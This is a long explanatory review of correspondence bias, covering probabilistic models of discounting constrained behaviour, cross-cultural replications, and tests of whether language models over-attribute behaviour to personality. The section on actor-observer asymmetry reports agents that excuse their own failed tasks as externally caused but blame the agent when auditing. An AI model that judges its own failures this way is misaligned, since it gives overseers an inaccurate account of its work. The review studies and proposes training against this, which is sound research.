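The estimates move further towards neutral when the pressure is stronger, because chance differences between essays obscure the author's attitude more when the essay reflects less of it. Jennings's figures correspond to a population centred on neutral, where attitudes vary three times as much as the essays vary around their expected positions. For that population, the observer keeps about 84 per cent of the initial estimate at $s = 0.25$ and 36 per cent at $s = 0.75$.

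Readers sometimes infer from a weak essay that the writer holds the opposite view, as they did from the balanced speech in the second Castro experiment. In 1971 Jones and three colleagues found that readers thought the author of a weak assigned essay in favour of legalising marijuana was against it. In a 1974 study by Arthur Miller, readers inferred less about a writer's view from a weak essay but didn't infer the opposite view, though Miller noted that his essays weren't as weak as those in the 1971 study. Walker and colleagues make a similar point about letters of recommendation. Because teachers feel obliged to write them, a lukewarm letter counts against the student.

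Jennings also fits the model to the first Castro experiment, assuming that few people supported Castro and setting $s$ to 0 for a free choice and 0.6 for an assignment. The estimates come close to the original averages. The model's observer is also less certain about the writer of the assigned pro-Castro essay, which Jennings compares with the wide spread of readers' answers in that group. The comparison is loose because one reader's uncertainty is different from disagreement between readers. Jennings picked 0.6 because it fitted, so the match shows that a consistent reader could have given those answers, but not that the actual readers reasoned this way.

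In a more direct test, 246 people read essays about the death penalty and were told that the author's side had been assigned at random. They rated authors who argued in favour at 0.98 and authors who argued against at −0.90. As the model predicts, readers inferred less when they thought the author had little choice, and more when the essay seemed stronger than the assignment required. Readers who didn't accept that the assignment was outside the author's control inferred more (1.21) than those who did (0.73). However, the correlations Jennings reports range from 0.14 to 0.24 in size, so each accounts for at most about 6 per cent of the variation between readers.

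### Adding pressure to disposition

Walker and colleagues use a different formula, in which the log-odds of an action are a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{action})}{1-P(\text{action})} = \text{pressure} + \text{disposition}$$

Each term can be any number, and a negative one makes the action less likely. The formula matches the Bradley-Terry model, with pressure added to the difference in scores. The paper's example is a museum with a donation jar. A visitor with a disposition of 1 donates 73 per cent of the time when nobody is watching. If a stern attendant raises that to 92 per cent, the attendant's pressure is about 1.5.

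An observer who sees a donation can then estimate how generous the visitor is. Suppose half of all visitors would donate unwatched, so that the average disposition is 0. The estimate for someone who donates without pressure is 0.39. If the jar is missing and the visitor leaves money anyway, the estimate rises to 0.75. If the attendant has just pleaded that the museum will close without help, it falls to 0.08. It stays above 0 because a few people would still not donate.

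For the Castro experiment, Walker and colleagues assume that the assignment has a pressure of 2, enough to make 88 per cent of neutral people comply, and that dispositions average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5. On the original scale from 10 to 70, the gap between the two essays is then about 40 points under free choice and 25 under assignment. The model's retained share is about 0.6, slightly more than the readers' 0.50. They don't try to match the data exactly, and argue that partial discounting appears under any sensible assumptions. It disappears only when more than 98 per cent of neutral people would comply.

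The formula also explains why constraints sometimes seem to make no difference. In another part of the 1971 research, a political questionnaire led readers to expect a conservative or a liberal author. When the essay matched that expectation, readers inferred much the same attitude whether or not the author had chosen the side. The constraint mattered when the essay contradicted the expectation, with a supposed conservative arguing for legalisation or a supposed liberal arguing against it. An unbiased observer would show the same pattern, because an essay that confirms what the observer already believes gives little reason to revise that belief.

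Their strongest evidence against the fundamental attribution error is Quattrone's *Overattribution and unit formation* (1982), which reversed the usual question. In two experiments with 112 undergraduates, readers knew the author's opinion, knew that the author had been free to choose a side, and read an essay that matched that opinion. The opinion was enough to explain the essay, but readers still inferred that something in the situation had also encouraged it. If people generally underestimate the influence of situations, they shouldn't infer it when they don't need it to explain what someone wrote.

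The log-odds formula treats the two cases symmetrically. An observer who knows the pressure infers some disposition from the action, and an observer who knows the disposition infers some pressure, because neither cause guarantees what the person will do. Quattrone instead explains the result by anchoring, in which readers start from whichever cause they have to judge and adjust too little for the other. Anchoring also predicts both results, so the study counts against a general neglect of situations but can't show whether readers adjusted by the right amount. Walker and colleagues also mention that the cover story told readers the researchers were interested in pressure from experimenters, which could have prompted readers to consider it.

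### How many people would refuse?

How much an observer should discount a constrained choice depends on how many people would refuse to comply. Both sides of the dispute cite Sherman's 1980 study. Gilbert and Malone use it to show that people underestimate the pressure to comply, since few students expected to write an essay against their own views. Walker and colleagues note that fewer than 70 per cent of students complied, and conclude that the pressure isn't overwhelming.

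*Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reports figures for 36 students in two groups of roughly equal size. In the group that was only asked to write the essay, 67 per cent agreed. The other group first had to predict what they would do, and 29 per cent said they would write it. When they were then asked, 33 per cent agreed, apparently because making the prediction had changed their behaviour. So the students' predictions were about right for themselves but far too low for people who hadn't made any.

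The two figures lead to very different benchmarks. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of people support the cause. If 98 per cent comply when told to argue their own side and 29 per cent comply when told to argue the other side, an unbiased observer's retained share is 0.48. If 67 per cent comply when told to argue the other side, the share is 0.15. A reader who shared the students' low expectations could therefore follow Bayes' rule exactly and keep about as much of the inference as the Castro readers did. If the higher figure were true, that would be about three times too much.

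The 67 per cent figure also weakens Walker and colleagues' claim that their own assumption of 88 per cent is conservative by comparison. Their 88 per cent describes neutral people, whereas Sherman's students were writing against their own views. Under the museum formula with a pressure of 2, a person whose disposition is one standard deviation against the assigned side would comply only 38 per cent of the time. Raising that to 67 per cent would require a pressure of about 3.2, at which 96 per cent of neutral people would comply. The retained share would then fall from about 0.6 to 0.4.

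That is still well above 0.15, even though both calculations assume that 67 per cent of opponents comply. They differ because the log-odds version includes some opponents so strongly opposed that most of them would refuse, so whoever wrote an assigned essay is unlikely to be one of them. Both figures are uncertain, because only about 18 students received the request without first making a prediction, and a polite request from an experimenter may be easier to refuse than an exam question. The Castro readers' share of 0.50 is higher than both, but their data are too imprecise to distinguish it from 0.4.

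### Consistent but wrong

Jennings distinguishes a judgement's internal consistency, which is whether it follows from the observer's beliefs, from its external validity, which is whether it agrees with the facts. A judgement can be consistent but still wrong if the beliefs behind it are false. Morris and Larrick's readers were internally consistent, but Jennings thinks that people's judgements probably lack external validity. He cites a 1989 study by Reeder, Fletcher and Furman, in which participants estimated the attitudes of other participants who had written essays under constraint. The estimates were closer to the positions in the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported.

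Part of the dispute is therefore about what "bias" means. Jones and his colleagues conceded in 1971 that inferring an attitude from constrained behaviour is clearly wrong only if everyone would have complied. Suppose a reader wrongly expects most people to refuse an assignment, but reasons correctly from that expectation. That reader is unbiased by the standard of consistency but biased by Gilbert and Malone's, which also covers errors caused by false expectations.

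Almost any judgement can be made to look rational if we suppose that the observer underestimates situations, but Walker and colleagues warn that this would only restate the bias in the language of probability. They think that Jennings does this, and that their own account avoids it because it also covers Quattrone's result. But their account also needs an estimate of the pressure, and if that estimate is too low, the observer will infer too much about the author.

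Getting the estimates of pressure from other people can reduce this freedom. In a 2021 study by Walker and Vul, one group estimated how many people could throw a coin into various containers, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. Another group judged the skill of someone who had made or missed a throw, and their judgements fitted the first group's estimates. Using separate groups is a stricter test than asking the same people for both, although nobody checked how many throws would actually go in.

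The experiments on distracted observers are harder for the probabilistic account to explain. Listeners who were waiting to give their own speech saw a gap between the assigned speakers' views on abortion that was about twice as wide as the one other listeners saw, though they remembered the assignment just as well. Unless distraction changed their beliefs about how many people comply, at least one of the groups wasn't following the rule. Walker and colleagues leave such studies out because the studies assume the bias rather than test for it. But a gap that grows when people are distracted suggests that some of the error comes from the reasoning itself, as Gilbert and colleagues proposed.

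### The right amount of discounting

A learned evaluator should therefore discount a constrained choice only as much as the facts support, which rarely means disregarding it completely. In the example with 1,000 students, it should put the chance that an assigned author supports the cause at 26 per cent. An answer of 60 per cent would show correspondence bias, while 20 per cent would be a smaller error in the other direction, because it doesn't account for the opponents who refused. An evaluator that learned to disregard every constrained choice would also lose the evidence that a refusal or a half-hearted essay provides.

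If the evaluator answers 60 per cent, we also need to know why. It may be wrong about how many opponents comply, or it may have the right number and fail to use it. A test that states the compliance rates can separate these errors, because every evaluator then works from the same figures and there is only one correct answer.

The same calculation applies to Mara's coffee. Suppose that 20 per cent of people prefer decaf to regular, that 90 per cent of them would buy a cup at a kiosk that sells only decaf, and that 60 per cent of those who prefer regular would too. One purchase raises the chance that Mara prefers decaf from 20 to 27 per cent, because people who prefer regular are more likely to go without. An assistant that counted ten receipts as independent evidence would reach 94 per cent. That would be right if everyone made a fresh decision each morning with those probabilities. If the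 same people buy every day out of habit, the nine later receipts add no evidence and the chance stays at 27 per cent.

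## Does the bias differ between cultures, and between the languages of a prompt?

Countries can differ in how common an attitude is and in how many people would refuse to argue against it, so readers in Seoul and Michigan could draw different conclusions from the same assigned essay without either making a mistake. Most cross-cultural researchers have asked the simpler question of whether people in some places infer less from constrained behaviour than people elsewhere. Researchers have since tested language models for a similar difference by changing the language of the prompt.

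### Experiments in East Asia

In 1991 Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama suggested that correspondence bias might be limited to people who think of themselves as independent of others, as Westerners tend to. Early cultural psychologists expected not to find it in East Asia, as Toyama recounts in *Reexamination of the cultural differences in attribution process* (2023), but experiments kept finding it there. Richard Nisbett later accepted that East Asians also infer attitudes from constrained behaviour, but argued that making the constraint conspicuous affects their judgments more than it affects Westerners'.

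Incheol Choi and Nisbett (1998) tested Koreans and Americans with essays for and against capital punishment. Carleton College's *Choi & Nisbett (1998)* gives the samples as 202 students at the University of Michigan and 159 at Sogang University in Seoul. When participants read an essay and judged its author, Koreans and Americans showed much the same bias. When they first had to write an essay for an assigned side, the bias weakened among the Koreans but persisted among the Americans, as it had among readers in the second Castro experiment. Women made up half of the Michigan sample but 13 per cent of the Seoul sample, so some of the difference could be due to sex rather than country.

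In 1999, Douglas Krull and colleagues compared Americans with Taiwanese, using essays that argued either that heredity shapes personality or that environment does. The two groups showed a similar bias. In 2004, Takahiko Masuda and Kitayama found a difference between Japanese and Americans when the constraint was very conspicuous, because the observers themselves determined which side the other person would argue.

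Yuri Miyamoto and Kitayama instead varied how strongly the essay indicated the writer's attitude. In their 2002 study, 49 Japanese and 58 American undergraduates read an essay about the death penalty and learned afterwards that the writer had not chosen which side to argue. Essays that were good evidence of the writer's attitude produced an equally strong bias in both groups. The table shows the results for essays that were weak evidence, on a scale from 1 (against the death penalty) to 15 (in favour), along with those of a much larger replication. The last column, Cohen's d, is the gap divided by the typical spread of answers among people who read the same essay.

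| Readers of the weak essays | Essay in favour | Essay against | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2002 | 10.82 | 3.30 | 7.52 | 2.47 |
| Japanese, 2002 | 9.27 | 7.02 | 2.25 | 0.74 |
| All samples, 2018 replication | 10.98 | 4.45 | 6.53 | 1.82 |

The 2002 figures come from only about 30 Americans and 25 Japanese. The Japanese result is consistent with anything from no bias at all to a d of about 1.6, but the difference between the two countries is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A second study traced part of the difference to the inferences participants made while judging the writer.

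The four studies suggest that, in the basic design, the bias is about as strong in East Asia as in the United States, but that it is weaker in East Asia when the constraint is easy to notice or the essay reveals little. This is more specific than the familiar claim that Westerners explain behaviour by the person and East Asians by the situation.

### The Many Labs 2 replication

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychological experiments, including Miyamoto and Kitayama's, with participants in 36 countries. They used the weak essays, the condition in which the cultural difference had appeared. The 7,197 participants showed a very large bias, which was statistically significant in every sample. Participants also expected the writers to express the assigned view if they could talk freely about the death penalty.

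To compare cultures, the project divided its samples into "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and "less WEIRD" groups. The value of d was 1.81 in the WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the less WEIRD ones. This difference is tiny and opposite to the expected direction, and the margins of error make it unlikely that the bias is more than about 0.1 stronger in the WEIRD samples. In 2002 the Americans had exceeded the Japanese by 1.73.

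The project therefore replicated the bias but found no sign of a cultural difference. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2002 study as successfully replicated, but the sentence it gives in support is about the bias in general, not the difference between cultures.

Klein and colleagues draw no conclusions about the original cultural difference, because "less WEIRD" does not mean Japanese. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) object more strongly to dividing countries this way, since it groups China with South Africa and Uruguay, and Chile with Sweden. Americans made up 39 per cent of the project's participants, and the average participant came from a country culturally closer to the United States than Germany is. In their simulations,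 the project had a 28 per cent chance of detecting even a strong influence of culture.

The last of these objections matters less for correspondence bias than for most of the other experiments. The simulation assumed an effect of 0.35, which is typical of social psychology, and the correspondence bias effect is about five times as large. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also reanalysed the data with a finer measure of cultural distance, and the project's conclusions hardly changed. The objection to the categories is more serious, because researchers can't use a group that includes both China and Uruguay to test a claim about East Asians.

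Miyamoto and Kitayama replied in a commentary, listed on the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report* page, whose title calls the cultural differences "systematic and multifaceted". An anonymous notebook, *Data Prepping*, analyzes part of the project's data by country. The gap between the two essays differed between Japan and the United States (p = 0.04) and between China and the United States (p < 0.001). If half of each sample read each essay, both differences come to about 2.4 points on the 15-point scale. But these tests don't indicate which country in each pair had the wider gap, and only 38 of the participants were Japanese. The results are a good reason to run a proper comparison between East Asia and the United States, but they show little on their own.

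### Asking about the constraint first

Toyama tested the other half of the pattern, which concerns conspicuous constraints. She recruited 200 Japanese and 200 American adults online and gave them a short text arguing that either heredity or environment determines personality. The text came from a student in a writing group, and participants learned that the group's leader had assigned the student's position. Half the participants then estimated the student's real view immediately. The others first answered questions about how much influence the leader had and how freely the student could write.

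The estimates ran from 1 (heredity matters most) to 7 (environment matters most). The gaps between the two texts were as follows:

| | Estimated straight away | Estimated after the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| Americans | 0.98 | 0.42 |

With the questions, the gap fell by similar amounts in the two countries, 62 per cent in Japan and 57 per cent in the United States. Under Nisbett's claim, the questions should have helped the Japanese more than the Americans. Toyama concludes that the basic process of inference is the same in both countries and that the bias disappears once people think about the constraint.

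The second conclusion is a little too strong. The remaining gaps weren't statistically significant, but each group had only about 50 people, and both gaps were in the direction of the bias. The reduction wasn't significant for the Americans alone, although it was when Toyama analysed both countries together. A safer conclusion is that the questions removed more than half of the gap, and that nothing suggests they worked only in Japan.

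Toyama's result conflicts with Choi and Nisbett's finding that Americans kept the bias after writing assigned essays themselves. This may be because Toyama's questions directed attention to the person being judged. People who have just written an assigned essay know what it is like to be told which side to take, but they may not connect this with the person they are judging.

### Can different opinions look like a different bias?

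The Americans in Toyama's experiment placed the writer closer to the heredity end of the scale than the Japanese did, whichever text they had read (3.28 on average against 4.05). The Americans' own opinions were also closer to heredity (3.21 against 4.38). When Toyama adjusted for participants' own opinions, the difference between the countries' estimates was no longer significant. She suggests that people use their own view to guess what is normal in their country, then use that guess as their default estimate of a stranger's view.

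Beliefs about what is normal can also change the gap between the two essays, which researchers usually treat as the measure of bias. Jennings and Kaiping Peng argue this in a poster, *A Bayesian Reexamination of Cross-Cultural Differences in Attitude Attribution*. They simulated two observers who reasoned identically and differed only in how they thought attitudes were distributed. One observer's gap resembled that of the Japanese participants in Miyamoto and Kitayama's second study, and the other's resembled that of the Americans. Comparing the gaps would have led researchers to conclude wrongly that the first observer was less biased.

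A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that people in two countries comply at the rates used earlier, 98 per cent when told to argue their own side and 70 per cent when told to argue the other. In one country half of the population supports the death penalty, and in the other nine in ten people do. An unbiased observer who knows all this would reach the following estimates:

| Chance that the author supports the death penalty | Half support it | Nine in ten support it |
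|---|---|---|
| Author told to argue in favour | 58.3% | 92.6% |
| Author told to argue against | 41.7% | 86.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 17 | 6 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The gap is about a third as wide in the second country, although the observer uses the same rule and the constraint is equally strong. When nearly everyone supports the death penalty, one essay can't move the estimate far. Dividing by the gap under free choice doesn't remove the difference between the countries. If 95 per cent of free writers argue their own side, the retained share is 0.19 in the first country and 0.09 in the second. The gap in log-odds is the same in the two countries, because changing the starting odds shifts both estimates equally on that scale. Researchers could therefore separate the two explanations by asking for probabilities, but most of these studies asked for ratings on a scale.

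Jennings and Peng call their choice of parameters speculative, so they have shown only that different opinions could explain some of the difference between Japan and the United States. *Many Labs 2* provides a partial check. Its participants estimated the attitude of the average student in their own country, and those estimates made no detectable difference to the gap (p = 0.58). But the analysis tested whether the gap steadily widened or narrowed as the estimates rose. In the example, the gap is narrow when almost everyone is in favour, and it would be equally narrow if almost everyone were against. The analysis could miss that pattern, so different opinions remain a possible explanation.

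In *Many Labs 2*, the more persuasive participants found the essay, the wider the gap was. One would expect this if readers everywhere treat a strong assigned essay as better evidence than a weak one. A translation that makes an essay more or less convincing could therefore create an apparent cultural difference.

### Prompts in Chinese and English

Research on language models has drawn on the broad contrast between East and West more than the specific pattern. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave psychological tests in Chinese and English to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. In one test, the models judged whether someone's behaviour was due to personality or to the situation. Across the tests of thinking style, their answers were more "holistic" in Chinese, giving more weight to context, and more "analytic" in English.

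MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that telling a model in English to "assume the role of a Chinese person" moved its answers noticeably towards the Chinese pattern. This suggests that the prompt's language is only one of several cues that affect the answer.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that the original study used two models and only 12 short scenarios for the attribution test. They couldn't repeat it exactly because Lu, Song and Zhang hadn't released their materials, so they wrote 30 new scenarios and gave them to eight newer models. For each scenario, each model used a seven-point scale to rate four statements about the causes of the behaviour.

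Across all eight models, the language of the prompt made almost no difference to the ratings (d = 0.02). Five models showed no detectable effect. Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese (d = 0.54), while GPT's and ERNIE's were each about 0.18 points lower. As a group, the models from Chinese companies didn't behave differently from the American ones. This is strong evidence against a uniform effect of language on these ratings, but language may still affect particular models.

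Some features of the replication could have hidden an effect. Sun and Wang say they asked models to answer the attribution test as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Given Lu, Song and Zhang's findings, that should have pulled the English answers towards the Chinese ones. Sun and Wang also tried a prompt without any role, and report no significant difference between the two prompts. However, their sample instructions tell the model not to assume unstated personality traits and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacks detail. These instructions discourage the inference that the test is meant to detect.

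The scoring raises another problem, because the results give one average difference per model even though the statements covered both internal traits and external pressures. Unless the researchers reversed the ratings for one kind of statement, a model that moved from blaming the person to blaming the situation could have the same average.

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a story about an employee who was always late and asked them to rate ten possible reasons. Each model answered 100 times in each language. The researchers combined the ratings into separate scores for individual and collective causes, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

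| | Chinese prompts | English prompts | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective causes | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 |
| Individual causes | 4.68 | 4.74 | 0.23 |

Both differences are in the direction that cross-cultural research on people would predict, but they are very small. The shift in collective attribution is 0.12 points on a scale that spans six points. Its d of 0.34 makes it look larger because d here compares the shift with the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer, would reduce that variation and could raise d even if the averages stayed the same. In human studies, d compares a difference with the variation between people, so the two kinds of d aren't equivalent.

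The choice of model mattered more than the language. ERNIE scored higher than GPT-4o on collective causes (3.17 against 2.81, d = 1.14), but it also scored slightly higher on individual causes. On individual causes, only ERNIE's scores changed with the language. The other tests didn't show a consistent cultural style either. When people are asked which two of three things belong together, East Asians tend to choose by relationship, pairing a seagull with the sky rather than with a dog. ERNIE did this less often in Chinese than in English.

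All 400 answers concern the same story about a late employee. More repetitions make the estimate for that story more precise, but can't show whether the result would hold for another one. Collective causes also aren't quite the same as constraints. Blaming the employee's team for his lateness shifts the explanation from one person to a group, but the group may have been just as free to act differently.

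### What a language effect would show about an evaluator

None of these model studies measured correspondence bias directly, because they asked models to explain behaviour rather than to infer an attitude from it. A direct test would describe a constrained choice, ask what the person prefers, and compare the answer with the one given for a free choice. A multilingual version would also need to vary how conspicuous the constraint is, because the human studies disagree about how that affects the bias. In the basic design, Japanese and American readers showed about the same bias, so a model that imitated both perfectly might show no difference between languages.

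A finding that language makes no difference is not evidence that an evaluator correctly discounts constrained choices. Suppose a judge is told about Mara's purchase of decaf from the clinic kiosk and given the earlier figures for how many people prefer decaf and how many would buy it there. The correct probability that she prefers decaf is 27 per cent in any language. If the judge answers 27 per cent in Chinese and 60 per cent in English, it is overinterpreting the purchase in English. If it answers 60 per cent in both, it shows no language effect but overinterprets the purchase just as much in each language.

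If the description leaves out those figures, different answers in the two languages may be justified. A description in Chinese could suggest that the customer lives in China, where decaf may be more or less popular than in Canada. Stating where Mara lives would remove most of that ambiguity, and the judge should then give the same estimate in both languages. If it doesn't, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct one. The translation could still explain the difference, since a phrase meaning "was asked to" describes a weaker constraint than one meaning "had to".

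If an evaluator is used worldwide, such an inconsistency would make its inferences about people depend partly on the language they use. It could build two different profiles of a bilingual customer from identical purchases, depending on whether she wrote in English or Chinese. The small effect Hu and colleagues found would rarely change a clear judgement but could change a close one. Qwen's shift of more than half a point is large enough to matter more often. Sun and Wang could not have predicted it from the fact that Qwen's developer is Chinese, because the other three Chinese models did not show the same shift. Developers would have to test each evaluator in every language in which it is meant to be used.

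## Do language models neglect circumstances when they explain or judge behaviour?

A model can give the same answer in Chinese and English and still read too much into a person's behaviour in both. Researchers have looked for this tendency by asking language models about job interviews, failed computer tasks, exam results, accidents and kidney transplants. In none of these studies did they present the same essay once as the writer's own choice and once as an assignment, and then ask the model what the writer believes, so the results can't be used to calculate a retained share, which was about one half for the Castro readers. Most models do respond to circumstances, and in the transplant study they respond to one circumstance more than people do.

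### Inferring a trait or giving advice?

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. They define one of these, "overattribution", as attributing behaviour too much to personal characteristics rather than external factors. In their published example, a well-qualified job candidate seems irritable and disengaged in an interview, and the model must choose between asking whether something is wrong and concluding that the candidate is a poor fit. The second answer counts as biased.

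This is a question about what to do. An interviewer who suspects that the candidate is bad-tempered might still ask, because there is no harm in asking. One who suspects that the candidate slept badly might still reject them if several others did well. The example mentions no circumstance that would explain the irritability, so a model that answers "poor fit" hasn't ignored a known constraint. At most it has failed to imagine one. Gilbert and Malone would count that as correspondence bias, but it falls outside the narrower definition.

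Models often gave the biased answer. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, did so in 51 per cent of its responses to the overattribution scenarios, compared with 26 per cent on average across the eight biases. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9 per cent, but made overattribution worse by up to 8.8 per cent. This resembles the error of the viewers who judged a woman more anxious by nature because they knew she was discussing sex. The resemblance depends on what the extra details were, though, because further signs of bad temper would justify a firmer conclusion about the candidate, whereas a mention of a cancelled train would not. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced most of them.

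*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) shows how far a model's advice can differ from its judgement of a person. The study gave 12 models, in 19 configurations, questions about kidney transplants that other researchers had already put to people. Patient A and Patient B need the same kidney, and only Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet. When asked whether Patient B was responsible for that behaviour, the models averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale and people averaged 4.42.

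People and models no longer agreed when they had to choose who received the kidney. In a related set of scenarios, 67.6 per cent of people gave it to Patient A. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on did so 9.4 per cent of the time, and models without it 24.7 per cent. Most models chose to decide at random. Hosseini and colleagues also read the written reasoning of models that rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose at random. In that reasoning, the models usually acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside on grounds of fairness.

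A model's advice therefore doesn't always show how it would describe the person. A judge could pass the overattribution test by always asking the irritable candidate what was wrong, and still write "irritable" in the candidate's profile.

### Changing the observer's role

Many bias tests compare two versions of a prompt that differ in one respect. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 such tests for 30 biases in management decisions, and found each bias in at least some of the 20 models. One type of test compares an actor's view of behaviour with an observer's, but keeps the person's circumstances the same. The score is the difference between the two answers relative to the larger one, so a small change in the model's answer can produce a high score. In the simplest case, a shift from 1 to 2 on a seven-point scale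 scores the same as a shift from 3 to 6.

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to failures by AI agents. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failed tasks in which the fault could lie with the agent or with something outside it, such as a vague request. Half of the records involved a person and an agent, and the other half involved one agent that made a plan and another that carried it out. Each model tested read every record twice, once as the agent reviewing its own work and once as an outside auditor, and each time had to choose an internal or an external cause.

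The table shows how often the model's chosen cause changed with its role, out of 100 records of each kind. "Expected" means the model chose an external cause in the agent's role and chose the agent as the cause in the auditor's role. "Reverse" means the opposite.

| Model | Person and agent: expected | Person and agent: reverse | Two agents: expected | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
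| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

Li and colleagues summarise this as a change in over 20 per cent of cases for most models. All six models exceeded 20 per cent when both parties were agents, but only three did when one party was a person.

Some of the changes may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, but noise should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed in the expected direction 31 times and in reverse 8 times, so the role probably accounts for about 23 of its 39 changes. A changed answer can also reflect only a small change in judgement. The records were ambiguous by design, and a model that put the chance of an internal fault at 48 per cent in one role and 52 per cent in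 the other would change its answer.

A consistent model doesn't necessarily judge well either. GPT-5.1 changed its answer in only 6 of the 100 records that involved a person, because it blamed the agent in the other 94 whichever role it was given. The researchers named the effect after a human asymmetry that averages close to zero but does appear for negative events, and all of these records describe failures. But the records have no correct answers, so they can't show whether the auditor blamed the agent too much or the agent excused itself too readily.

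### Training a model to check what was missing

To train a model out of this habit, Li and colleagues needed failures with a known cause. They used questions about financial data and questions that required a database query. One stage of the system retrieved evidence, and the next used it to write an answer. A failure had an external cause if the retrieved evidence lacked something the answer needed, and an internal cause if the evidence was complete but the answer was still wrong. These cases resemble Mara's kiosk more closely than the ambiguous records do, because the answering agent couldn't use evidence it never received.

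GPT-5.1 wrote two sample diagnoses for each question, one as a defensive agent and one as a critical reviewer, and both had to end with the same cause. Each diagnosis began with a reaction typical of the role, such as an agent's complaint about missing context, then checked that reaction against the evidence and reached a conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate these diagnoses. They then had it make eight attempts at each question and rewarded attempts that followed the format, named the right cause and answered the question correctly. They call the trained model ReTAS.

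In the table, "role effect" is the percentage of cases in which the model blamed something external when it was in the agent's role but blamed the agent when it was in the reviewer's role.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Finance: right cause | Finance: role effect | Database: right cause | Database: role effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted in two roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Three-step prompt, no training | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
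| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The two-role prompts cast the model as a defensive executor or a critical observer. Part of the effect in the first row may therefore come from the model following an instruction to be defensive.

The gain in accuracy is convincing for the financial questions, where always giving the most common diagnosis would be right 42 per cent of the time. It is less convincing for the database questions, because nothing had gone wrong in 672 of the 1,034 cases. If every case counted equally, a program that always reported success would score 65 per cent and beat ReTAS. Imitation without the later reward stage also did almost as well as ReTAS on these questions, scoring 61.2 per cent with a role effect of 10.6 per cent.

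Training on the financial questions carried over to the ambiguous records. When both parties were agents, changes in the expected direction fell from 29 in 100 to 11 in 100. Developers can apparently teach a small model to check whether an agent had what it needed before blaming it. It is unclear whether the same training would make a model check which options were available before inferring a preference, because the training cases all concern faults in a task.

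### Explaining success and failure

Attribution researchers often divide causes into internal ones, such as effort and ability, and external ones, such as luck and the difficulty of a task. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, used this division to look for social prejudice. They gave three models short statements about someone who had succeeded or failed, for instance in a mathematics competition, and offered these four causes as explanations. The statements signalled the person's gender, nationality, race or religion, partly through names. The full set contains 140,000 prompts. The score for each group is

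$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that explanation. Suppose a model gives effort 40 per cent, ability 20, difficulty 30 and luck 10. Then $d$ is 0.2. If it gave ability 40 per cent and effort 20, $d$ would still be 0.2. Yet ability is a lasting trait, while effort may describe a single afternoon, so equal scores can hide different conclusions about the person.

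Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest of the three models, favoured external causes. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B favoured internal ones, above all effort. When the statement mentioned a second person who had also failed, all three attributed more of the failure to internal causes.

Explanations also varied with identity. Raj and colleagues conclude that the models gave marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are less uniform. The models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and mostly external explanations for both White and Black men.

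The statements contain almost nothing about the person's circumstances, as the researchers acknowledge, so no answer is correct. A model that chooses effort over luck as the explanation hasn't neglected a stated constraint. The differences between groups are a more serious problem, because the models were explaining the same events for each group. A judge could attribute one customer's purchases to taste and another's to necessity because of their names. Its inferences might look right on average even if it was wrong about both customers.

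Models can also give a person's aims too little weight. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) studied the classification of social media posts written during disasters. The researchers asked Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma which kind of cause matters more for identifying what an author intends. They judged that all three gave too little weight to causes within the person, which is the opposite of correspondence bias. But the question was about the task in general, and a model's answer may not match how it judges a particular author.

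One post addressed anyone whose horses needed shelter from a wildfire and included a link. Llama 3, prompted to think step by step, classified it as a request for help. As a remedy, Salemi and colleagues propose that the same model first write down the author's goal. Llama 3 wrote that the author wanted to connect horse owners with a place that could take the animals, and then classified the post as an offer of help. When the task is to identify a post's theme, the model summarises the message instead of writing down the goal.

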